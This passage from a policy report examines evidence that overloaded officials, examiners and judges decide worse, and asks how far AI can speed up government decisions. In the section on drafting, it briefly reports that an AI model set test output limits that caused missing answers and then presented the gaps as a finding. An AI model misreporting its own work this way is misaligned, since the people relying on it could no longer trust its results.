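Other experiments found no harm, or the opposite of what the theory predicts. In 1991, Driskell and Salas tested whether groups under stress leave decisions to their leaders. According to a Simons Center summary, both leaders and members became more receptive to information from others. *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) cites an experiment by Janice Kelly and Steven Karau in which groups short of time did better than unhurried ones at a problem they could solve only by pooling what each member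 knew. In a study of 2,708 people, described in QOSHE's *Threat Isn’t One Thing*, threat did not change reasoning scores. That is weak evidence about emergencies, because participants only imagined a bad future.

According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton predicted that a group would unite if it blamed an outside threat and thought it could win. If it blamed its own failings or expected to lose, they predicted more dissent and weaker leaders. The theory is hard to refute unless researchers find out beforehand what the group believes, because almost any reaction fits one of the two predictions. Staw and his colleagues also thought that rigidity could help when conditions had changed only a little, since a response that worked last time would probably work again. Their paper reviewed earlier research and contained no new data.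 *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the four decades of work that followed and concluded that researchers had often strayed from the theory's core arguments and still needed to clarify which threats cause rigidity.

The main weakness of this evidence on overload is that fear and workload are different. A team that expects to faint is threatened even if it has only one plan to write, unlike a ministry that is overloaded with forty routine decisions but faces no threat.

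### What leaders say in a crisis

Another line of research scores the reasoning in leaders' letters and speeches for integrative complexity. According to UBC's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*, this measure combines differentiation, which means seeing several sides of an issue, with integration, which means seeing how those sides connect. The score doesn't depend on what a person concludes. A leader who writes that the enemy understands only force would score low, while one who explains how a single offer could address both the enemy's fears and the need to deter it would score high.

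Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. Government leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the two crises that led to war (1914 and 1950) than in the three that ended peacefully (1911, 1948 and 1962). As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, scored speeches about the Middle East at the UN General Assembly, sampled from twenty years between 1947 and 1976. Speeches other than the Soviet Union's became less complex in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973.

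One explanation is that stress reduces leaders' ability to think carefully, which makes war more likely. The cause could also run the other way, since a government that has already decided to fight has little reason to acknowledge the other side's case. With only five crises, the pattern could also be a coincidence. Even if complexity had nothing to do with war, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the two crises with the simplest messages were the two that ended in war.

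A later study of the leaders of the three main great powers, *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison, 2023), weakens the evidence that stress simplifies thinking. The leaders' reasoning was simpler in crises that began with violence, but more complex in crises that threatened their country's existence or could do it grave damage. If stress alone simplified thinking, the gravest threats should have simplified it most. Leaders who reasoned more simply also responded in more extreme ways, but this relationship was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for violence and the gravity of the threat.

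People can use complex reasoning to argue for a terrible decision. The scores also don't measure how many other problems a leader was dealing with that week.

### Patent examiners with half the time

American patent law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot explain what is wrong with it must grant the patent. The examiner spends about 19 hours on an average application, much of it searching for earlier inventions. The Patent Office sets the hours per application by field and by the examiner's grade. In artificial intelligence, an examiner at the lowest grade in the study had 45.1 hours, and one at the highest had 23.4. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10% to 15%, though the applications get no easier.

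Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions as a natural experiment. Using 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, they compared about 9,000 examiners with themselves before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so newly promoted examiners were not choosing better inventions to review.

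The patent office granted 68% of applications. As examiners rose from the lowest grade to the highest, their time per application halved and the share they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The 10-point estimate comes from the analysis that best separates the effect of promotion from that of years of experience. Grant rates tended to fall gradually while examiners stayed at one grade for a long time, perhaps because they were learning to find better reasons for refusal, and then jumped at the next promotion.

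Hurried examiners also searched less and were less likely to object that an invention was obvious, an objection that usually requires piecing together several earlier documents. The additional patents seem to have been weaker. Inventors who won an American patent from a promoted examiner were less likely to also win one in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar rules but spend more on each application.

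Besides changing how much time examiners have, the top two promotions let them sign off some or all of their own work, so part of the rise in grant rates at those steps may reflect lighter supervision. Grant rates rose at the lower steps too, where supervision stayed the same. Frakes and Wasserman also assume that examiners with enough time usually make the right decision, which they cannot check case by case.

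Halving the time changed the outcome for perhaps one or two applications in ten, assuming the only effect was to turn some refusals into grants. This is a substantial loss of quality but far from a collapse.

### Crowded bankruptcy courts

When an American company files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a judge helps decide whether it can restructure its debts and keep operating or should close and sell its assets. The same judges handle personal bankruptcies. In 2005 Congress made it harder for individuals to file, and judges' average caseload fell from 1,059 hours a year to 566. Caseloads fell more in districts where most of the work had been personal cases. The drop was 62% in Oregon, for example, and 39% in northern California.

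Comparing districts in this way separates the effect of a judge's workload from that of a recession, which fills the courts and weakens companies at the same time. *Get in Line* (Iverson, 2018) found that when caseloads fell, large firms spent less time in court, firms whose cases were dismissed were less likely to file again, and banks wrote off less of their business lending. *Busy Bankruptcy Courts and the Cost of Credit* (Müller, 2017) studied the same change in the law and also found shorter bankruptcies and larger recoveries for lenders.

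When judges were less busy, they liquidated fewer small firms but more large ones, so heavy caseloads had helped large firms survive and made small firms more likely to fail. In a 2012 draft, Iverson attributed busy judges' leniency to fatigue: a tired judge puts off the final decision and defers to the company's managers, who stay in charge by default. This could be right for large firms, which can afford good lawyers. Small firms are less able to fight liquidation, which takes less court time than reorganisation, so busy judges may have chosen it for them more often.

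The draft had reported that busy judges liquidated fewer firms overall, so the direction of the effect on small firms is less certain than the finding that workload matters. The 2005 law also changed some rules for companies, such as limiting how long managers could keep the sole right to propose a rescue plan. Comparing districts controls for changes that affected all of them equally, but not for changes that mattered more in districts with many personal cases.

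Inexperienced judges make the effects of crowded courts worse. *Learning by Doing* (Iverson, Madsen and colleagues, 2018) found that bankruptcy judges take about four years to learn the work, that companies whose cases go to inexperienced judges have lower debt recovery rates, and that this effect is larger when courts are busy. Between 1980 and 2010, bankruptcy filings rose by 381%, while the number of judges, whose positions only Congress can create, rose by 53%.

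### When one problem crowds out another

For correlated arrival, the more specific question is whether people handle a problem worse because an unrelated one came at the same time. The most direct test would compare how the same government handled a crisis that came alone and a similar one that overlapped with another. A fair comparison is hard because overlapping crises often come in bad periods, when a government might be short of money or public trust, and either shortage could worsen its decisions even without overload.

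Studies of courts avoid some of this difficulty because chance or a decision made elsewhere can change a judge's workload. In the bankruptcy study, for example, a fall in household cases changed the outcomes for companies. Bert Huang, a law professor, found a similar effect in federal appeals courts, where a surge of immigration cases from 2002 raised the caseload of two courts by more than 40% and barely affected the others. Judges in those two courts began to overturn lower courts' decisions in civil cases less often than judges elsewhere, although civil cases were not part of the surge. They had apparently become more willing to let rulings stand. Fewer reversals do not prove worse decisions, however, because some of the earlier reversals may have been mistakes.

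Decio Coviello, Andrea Ichino and Nicola Persico studied Italian judges who received cases by lottery. Judges who by chance worked on more trials at once took longer to complete similar sets of cases. Much of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose two cases need ten days' work each. A judge who finishes one before starting the other closes them on days 10 and 20. A judge who alternates between them every day closes them on days 19 and 20, so the average wait rises from 15 days to 19.5 for the same amount of work. Institutions that start on every problem at once may therefore take longer on average to resolve them than those that let some wait, unless the waiting problems get worse in the meantime.

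Overlap can also affect which problems receive any help. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied the US government's response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Disasters were less likely to receive relief when they coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, which was unrelated to victims' needs. They concluded that the other news reduced coverage of the disasters and that officials responded to coverage. Because the shortage was in public attention, this is evidence about how problems reach decision-makers more than about how well overloaded officials decide.

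### How far the evidence goes

The table sets out where the overload fell in each case and what suffered.

| Decision-makers | Where the overload fell | Speed | Quality | Choice of what to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened teams | Attention; in the original theory, also lines of command | Not a main result | More errors | Overlooked less obvious information |
| Leaders in crises | Attention, if anywhere | Not measured | Simpler reasoning in some crises, more complex in others | Not measured |
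| Patent examiners | Hours per application | Fixed by quota | More doubtful patents | Fewer time-consuming objections |
| Bankruptcy judges | Queue of cases | Slower for large firms | More repeat filings and larger bank losses | Not measured |
| Appeals judges | Queue of cases | Not measured | Probably less scrutiny | Not measured |
| US disaster relief | Public attention | Not measured | Not measured | Some disasters lost out to unrelated news |

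The best-supported finding is that people with less time per case examine each case less closely. They then tend to make whichever decision takes the least work. Patent examiners tend to grant the patent, and appeal judges tend to leave the earlier ruling in place. The kind of error therefore depends on the rules. An overloaded agency that must approve a product unless it can show a danger would probably approve too much, while one that can't approve anything without proof of safety would build up a backlog.

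The evidence also supports the worry that unrelated problems compete for the same people, which is one way AI-driven harms could make each other worse. The evidence that leaders think badly in a major crisis is much weaker. Threat sometimes narrows attention, but time pressure can help a group pool what it knows, and leaders facing the gravest dangers seem to have reasoned in more complex ways. The results for the trained cadets and experienced judges suggest that practice matters too.

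Patent quality fell gradually as time ran short, whereas in the simple queue model delays grow sharply as an office nears its capacity. An overloaded institution may therefore have to choose between slightly worse decisions and much later ones. Hurrying is often the better choice for patents, because a court can strike down a bad one years later, but it is much more dangerous when nobody can reverse the decision.

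## Can AI widen decision-makers' capacity in time?

If officials decide worse when they have less time for each case, a tool that takes over part of their work should help by freeing some of their time. How much it frees depends on which part it takes over. A public decision has roughly nine steps: noticing a problem, gathering facts, forecasting what will happen, drafting options, consulting the people affected, bargaining with those who can block the plan, getting authorisation from a minister or legislature, carrying out the plan, and checking whether it worked. AI already speeds up some of these steps a great deal and barely affects others.

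### Noticing, facts and forecasts

Noticing a problem partly requires monitoring more data than people can read. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) suggests that US agencies could use AI to spot early signs of market manipulation or a supply chain break. These are proposals, and an early warning helps only if someone acts on it. For example, Victorian town councils had access to local death rates for a generation before they built sewers.

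The evidence on gathering facts is better. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, in which 143 staff answered questions about complex documents and analysed data. On the documents, staff with AI worked 34% faster and scored 17% higher than staff without it. On the data, they scored 12% lower and saved no significant time. Models have improved a lot since that trial, so AI may no longer lower scores on data analysis. The trial is still a useful warning that the same tool can help with one ordinary central bank task and harm performance on another.

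It is unknown whether officials who find facts faster also make better policy. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) is a registered trial that will give some Sri Lankan officials an AI system specialising in research relevant to their work and measure whether they use more evidence. The registration describes the question as untested, and the trial runs until January 2028.

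Forecasting is easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI models and people the same questions about future events and compares their Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. It projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend held, though its range of dates ran into 2028. Good forecasts of this kind would be cheap and quick to produce. But the questions in these tests have clear answers that arrive on a known date, whereas a minister usually wants to know what would happen under an untried policy.

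### Drafting options

Most government trials of AI have concerned everyday office work, such as drafting. In the trial described in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 British officials used an AI assistant to draft documents, summarise meetings and prepare reports during the last three months of 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*. Government software developers in a separate British trial reported saving 56 minutes a day, but they may have overestimated the savings out of optimism, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

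Self-reports are weak evidence because people remember the tasks that went quickly better than the ones they had to redo. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of the same assistant and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Even if the 26-minute figure is accurate, it is only about 6% of a working day.

Those trials used models from 2024. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested six much newer models on work closer to drafting policy options. It gave them 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of that standard on average. The paper counts this as failure, because a manager would have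 rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

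A draft that is four-fifths right can still save time, but less than the score suggests, because an official who doesn't know which fifth is wrong has to check all of it. The Epoch AI results suggest that the errors are in judgement, where they are hard to spot. In a policy paper, such an error would be a confident conclusion drawn from flawed analysis.

AI is getting close to the standard for some work. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now leave part of that work to AI. AI has also improved on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects such as architecture and video. The best AI agent matched a paid professional on 2.5% of projects when the index was new, and Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the time the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital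 Labor Automation*.

### Consulting and bargaining

The British government runs about 500 public consultations a year, and officials spend around 75,000 days analysing the answers, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). That is about 150 working days per consultation. A government team has built a tool called Consult to speed up this analysis. It lists the themes in the answers to each question and sorts every response under them.

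French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) evaluated Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew some 2,000 responses. Consult scored 0.76 on F1, where 1 is a perfect score. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that expert human reviewers agree with and the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool finds. Consult also ranked the themes in nearly the same order as the reviewers.

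Consult was tested on a larger scale in the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry, which received more than 50,000 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240. Its sorting matched that of at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the two groups matched each other only 55% of the time. These figures overstate Consult's advantage, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. F1 scores allow a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other, so it agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with one another.

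Experts checked the results in 22 hours, or about a second and a half for each of the 50,000 responses, so they can't have reread more than a small part. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds in the Scottish case, and at that pace 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours. Light checking is reasonable for sorting opinions into themes, where a few mistakes hardly change the ranking, but it would be poor for finding the one response that points out a fatal flaw in a plan. The commission's team seems to have recognized this, because it also read stakeholders' responses by hand.

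The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, evaluated a similar tool both blind, with reviewers unable to see its labels, and in a live pilot where reviewers could see and amend them. The blind evaluation is the stricter test, because a reviewer who sees a plausible label may simply accept it.

Sorting the answers is also only part of consulting. The water commission's call for evidence was open for about eight weeks, because companies, campaigners and customers needed time to read the questions and write replies. If they all used AI to write their replies, the government could shorten the period, but it would learn less about people's considered views.

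Evidence on AI in bargaining comes mostly from experiments. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, small groups of British participants wrote their opinions on a disputed public question. An AI system drafted a statement that the whole group might accept and revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Negotiators with a warm manner did better on all the main measures.

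Both results concern the wording of a compromise or the tactics of a deal. Neither involved a party that had to persuade its own members or that gained by delay. Towns that refused to build sewers in 1848 did so for reasons other than the wording of the proposal. AI might help bargaining most when the parties would agree if they could find the right terms, and least when one of them is better off without an agreement.

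### Authorising, carrying out and checking

An AI system can brief a minister, prepare answers to likely objections and check a bill against existing law. The minister still has to read the brief and take responsibility for the result, and a legislature has to vote. Governments are technically able to hand minor approvals to AI, and British engineers are already building tools to speed up planning decisions about new homes. But consequential decisions are usually reserved for a small number of people on purpose.

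Carrying out a decision can take minutes if it means changing a setting in one central computer system, but it takes years if it means training nurses or replacing pipes. Software repairs fall between the two, and volunteers could not keep up with the flaws that Anthropic's project found.

AI can continuously compare a policy's results with its targets, but a government could not rely on a model to assess a policy that the same model had drafted. In Epoch AI's November test, the models preferred their own output to better human work. A different model, or a direct measure of whether the policy worked, would be a better check.

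### The 100-day decision

Suppose a decision takes 100 days from first fact-finding to the minister's signature, and AI makes analysis and drafting 20 times faster. The split between steps is invented.

| Step | Days now | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | 15 | 0.75 |
| Forecasting | 10 | 0.5 |
| Drafting options | 15 | 0.75 |
| Consulting | 30 | 30 |
| Bargaining | 20 | 20 |
| Authorising | 10 | 10 |
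| Total | 100 | 62 |

Suppose a decision takes 100 days, 40 of them for analysis. If AI cuts the analysis to two days, the decision still takes 62. If the analysis were instant, it would take 60. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. When a fraction *f* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times as fast. Here *f* is 0.4 and *k* is 20, so the decision is about 1.6 times as fast.

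A process can become ten times faster only if the steps AI doesn't speed up take less than a tenth of the original time, however fast the rest becomes. If AI makes the other steps 20 times faster, the steps it doesn't speed up can take only about five days of a 100-day process.

Governments can shift work out of the slow steps. If ten of the 30 days of consulting were spent reading responses, and a tool like Consult made that 20 times faster too, the total would fall to about 52 days. Officials could also start bargaining while they were still drafting, or drop a step in an emergency, as Parliament did with most of its scrutiny in March 2020. The harm from dropping steps is easy to underestimate, because slowness sometimes protects people. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that, as AI replaces government staff, nobody will be left to refuse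 or delay an unlawful order.

Shortening each decision also doesn't necessarily let a ministry make more of them. Officials can work on something else while a consultation is open, so a ministry could have a dozen 62-day decisions under way at once. The number it makes in a year depends on the step with the least capacity. Suppose analysts can prepare 12 decisions a year and ministers have time for 15. If AI makes the analysts 20 times as fast, the ministry makes 15 decisions a year, 25% more than before, and the extra papers wait for ministers. To make more decisions, ministers could use AI mainly to shorten the papers that reach them, or delegate more of the decisions.

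### The same limit in software

AI has gone furthest in software, but final output there has grown much less than the activity that feeds it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Adopting all three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone, raised the number of saved changes by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and the number of released versions by only 30%.

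The developers chose whether to use AI, so some may have adopted it just as they were about to get busy. Demirer and colleagues found no difference between the two groups' trends before adoption, and as a check they ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI. A busy spell would not explain the gap between 180% and 30% as easily, because it should raise releases too.

They attribute this to people still having to review the code, decide what to release and launch it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. Any value below 1 means the two are poor substitutes, so extra AI output soon adds little. For illustration, if AI output and human effort count equally in a formula of the kind they use, doubling AI output raises the final result by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises the result by 26%.

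Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps did not. The extra apps may be low quality, or customers may take time to find them.

Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply outside software. A ministry would probably gain less, because most public decisions need the consent of people outside the office that drafts them, while a developer can often release a program alone. The elasticity could rise if AI became reliable enough for people to stop reviewing its work.

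### The adoption gap

Officials can't get these gains without access to the tools. Vaintrob argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in using AI and that the gap will probably widen. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, leaving little for the civilian agencies that would handle many AI-driven challenges. Vaintrob attributes the government's lag to scarce technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems, scattered data and legal requirements. Officials also have little reason to risk trying new tools, because they get the blame if a tool fails and little reward if it works.

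The same delay in adopting AI leaves an agency further behind when AI improves faster. Suppose an agency always uses models 18 months behind the best. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, the agency's models can handle tasks about a sixth as long as the best ones can. If it doubles every four months, they can handle tasks less than a twentieth as long. The delay also weakens the case for leaving a problem to later AI, since that AI can't help a government until officials are able to use it.

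Vaintrob's figures date from early 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had since sped up and spread to more uses, but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies. This is some evidence that the government can adapt at least somewhat. It is weaker evidence that the gap has closed, because companies' adoption also sped up over the same period.

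Slow adoption now can also lead to reckless adoption later. If a crisis convinced a government that it needed AI at once, agencies would have no time to test systems or train staff, and by then the models would be more powerful and a few suppliers might control them. Vaintrob therefore recommends simpler purchasing rules, better data and more technical staff now, along with emergency teams of outside experts who could join the government in a crisis. The emergency teams are the least convincing part, because approvals, contracts and training cause much of the delay in government, and a tool prepared by outsiders would still have to go through all of them during the emergency.

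Vaintrob does not favour rapid adoption regardless of the risks. A company that supplies AI to a government could use its position to escape oversight, and whoever controls the systems could shape what officials see. Rival states might also see rapid adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Vaintrob prefers to judge each measure separately, which is sensible because clear rules on low-risk uses can make adoption both safer and faster.

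### Protective tools first

The order in which AI abilities become useful depends partly on investment. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore argue for speeding up tools that help people handle the risks, such as automated negotiation between rival companies or countries. They also want AI to take over research on AI safety and information security early. If it did so soon enough relative to research on making AI more capable, safety techniques might keep up.

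The case is strongest when the protective tool needs something besides a better model, such as good data, an interface that officials trust or a record of past accuracy. Paying for these in advance can save months or years. The case is weaker when only a more capable model is missing, because that model will also help attackers, who can adopt it without following purchasing rules. For most governments, the delay in adopting tools therefore matters as much as the tools themselves.

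### When AI adds to the load

AI can also add to governments' workload. Companies and campaigners can use it to lobby, and Vaintrob expects rapid change to increase agencies' administrative burden, leaving them less capacity to deal with AI itself.

Automated submissions were a problem before modern language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had filed 7.7 million of them. Many of those comments repeated the same text, which made them easier to spot, but language models can make each one different. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students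 and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The response rate for GPT-3's letters was less than two percentage points lower than for the students' letters.

Tools like Consult can sort such a flood cheaply, but officials cannot use them to learn how many citizens hold a view if one person can send a million different letters. A government could require proof of identity, though this would discourage people who fear being named, or it could poll a random sample. Some submissions, such as appeals and legal claims, need individual attention however many arrive. If AI halved the time an official needed for each appeal but tripled the number of appeals, the total work would grow by half.

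Conflicting advice would be harder to sort through. Suppose five departments each ask an AI system to analyse a proposed ban on a chemical, each using its own assumptions about costs. The minister would receive five long, well-argued papers with different conclusions, instead of perhaps two thin ones. AI can compare the assumptions well, so the minister may still end up better informed. But whoever frames the comparison would have a lot of influence over the decision, and if every department used the same model, the five papers could share a mistake that nobody noticed.

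The danger is greatest when AI proposes irreversible actions faster than people can examine them. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, though many people would have been working on them at once. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know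 what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

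## Does past overload evidence apply when AI also changes the responders?

The patent examiners, bankruptcy judges and officer cadets in the studies of overload all worked without modern AI. Using those studies to predict how a ministry will cope with AI-driven challenges means applying findings from one setting to another, and the technology behind the challenges also changes the people who respond to them. For example, findings about examiners who search for earlier inventions by hand may be a poor guide to how examiners perform when software does the searching.

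### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticized how governments used statistical models of the economy. The models included a pattern from past data, in which unemployment was lower when prices rose faster. Some economists concluded from this that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Lucas explained how the pattern could be real and the conclusion still false. Sellers who see the price of their own goods rise can't tell at once whether customers want more of those goods or all prices are going up, so they treat part of any unexpected rise as real demand and produce more. In Lucas's model, that part is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² measures how much prices vary from one market to another and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, sellers respond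 to half of an unexpected rise. If a new policy then triples σ², they respond to only a quarter. If inflation stays high permanently, sellers come to expect it and it no longer raises output.

The Lucas critique is the general point that patterns in behaviour depend on how people have adapted to the rules around them, so a change of rules can change the pattern. Assuming the old pattern will hold can lead to large errors. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit that firms expected to come and go could have about seven times the effect of one they expected to be permanent, because firms would hurry to invest before it ended.

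Lucas distinguished between changes caused by new technology and changes caused by people adapting, and AI would bring both. A search tool that let an examiner check twice as many earlier patents in an hour would make a short deadline less harmful. But the Patent Office could halve the hours it gives examiners, and applicants could use AI to file twice as many applications. Either reaction could put examiners back under the old pressure, and no study from before AI could have measured how likely these reactions were.

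Lucas accepted that models that fail as guides to a new policy can still forecast the next few quarters well, partly because people usually adapt slowly. Old findings about overload should therefore remain useful for an office that adopts AI gradually, but be much less useful for one that hands over most of its casework in a year. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that Lucas's followers used his valid critique to discredit other people's models while wrongly treating their own as immune. The critique also applies to forecasts that AI will rescue overloaded officials, since they rest on trials in offices that had not yet reorganised around AI.

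### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out that checking whether a new setting resembles the old one can be circular. To know that the two are alike in the ways that matter, a researcher must already know how the new one works, and would then have little need of the old study. Steel called this the extrapolator's circle. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott suggests that many of the difficulties in research on language models are also problems of extrapolation.

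Steel's reply is to compare the mechanisms in the two settings, but only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, causes liver cancer in rats much more readily than in mice. Toxicologists can learn which animal is the better guide to humans without exposing people to the poison. They find the steps at which rats and mice process it differently, then test whether human tissue is more like the rat's or the mouse's at those steps. *Models and mechanisms* calls this comparative process tracing, and argues that it can justify applying evidence from one setting to another even when the two differ in ways that matter and researchers know little about the new one.

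When patent examiners have less time, they search less, find fewer reasons to refuse applications, and grant more patents. AI changes the search but not the law, which requires a grant unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse. Researchers could therefore focus on whether examiners who have AI still search less when they are short of time.

Khosrowi (2021), building on Steel's work, argues that some kinds of extrapolation are much harder than others. Predicting a reform's effect is one of the hard cases, because nobody can inspect the later steps of a process that hasn't started. Some offices already use AI and researchers can observe them, so the problem is less severe there. It is most severe for the large-scale use that governments might adopt in an emergency.

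### Carrying a result to a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, offer formal rules for applying a causal result from one population to another. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Under their method, a researcher draws a diagram of causes and marks every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. By leaving a mechanism unmarked, the researcher publicly assumes it is the same in both. The researcher can then use the diagram to work out whether the old result carries over and what extra data that requires.

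In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures how a treatment works at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If only the mix of ages differs, nobody has to repeat the trial:

Effect in New York = the sum, over all age groups, of (effect in Los Angeles at that age × share of New Yorkers of that age)

The same formula suggests how AI could make overload look worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that halving the time per case adds 2 errors per 100 routine cases and 12 per 100 hard ones. In an office where 80% of cases are routine, hurrying adds 4 errors per 100 cases. AI then takes over most of the routine work, and half of the cases left for people are hard. Hurrying now adds 7 errors per 100, although people are no worse at either kind of case. (The total number of errors could still fall, because people would handle fewer cases.)

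Applying past overload evidence to AI-driven challenges assumes that AI has not changed how people deal with a hard case. Pearl and Bareinboim show how a similar assumption can fail, using an example in which researchers want to apply treatment results from Los Angeles to New York but have recorded language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect how well the treatment works, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker with a given level of skill is likely to be younger than an equally skilled person in Los Angeles, so the Los Angeles results for each skill level will not apply to New York.

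Hours per patent application are likewise a stand-in for scrutiny. They mattered because examiners used them to search, and an examiner with good software may search far more in twenty hours than one without it. A finding about hours would then not apply to examiners with the software, but a finding about the amount of scrutiny still might.

AI doesn't change everything about how officials decide, so some findings about past overload may still apply. Sorting them by mechanism would help identify which ones.

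### Sorting the findings by cause

| Cause of the failure | Past findings it helps explain | What AI could remove | What AI leaves | What AI may worsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of human attention | Threatened teams missed information; disasters lost relief to other news | Some of the sorting and reminding | A minister's few hours; the public's interest in one story at a time | People may check less once the software seems reliable |
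| Slow handling of information | Hurried examiners granted more patents; busy appeals judges let more rulings stand | Much of the searching, reading and drafting | Judging whether the results are right | More applications, appeals and lobbying |
| Legal and political timetables | Bankruptcy filings far outgrew the number of judges | Very little | Notice periods, hearings, elections, fixed numbers of posts | Longer queues at the fixed steps, if papers reach them faster |
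| Need for consent | Victorian towns refused to pay for sewers | Time spent looking for acceptable terms | Refusal by people who gain from delay | Cheap, well-written arguments for every side |

Most of the findings have more than one cause, so sorting them takes judgement. Those on bankruptcy courts are the hardest to sort, because AI can summarise a company's accounts but only a judge can hold the hearing. If software took over the simple cases that new judges learn from, those judges might take even longer to become good at the difficult ones.

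Much of the best evidence comes from patent examiners and judges. Their failures depended heavily on slow handling of information, which is the cause AI changes most, so those studies may no longer apply. The findings about attention should transfer better because AI leaves human attention much as it was, but they come from small experiments and a handful of diplomatic crises. The evidence about consent is mostly historical. Forecasters who want evidence that probably still applies therefore have to rely on weaker studies.

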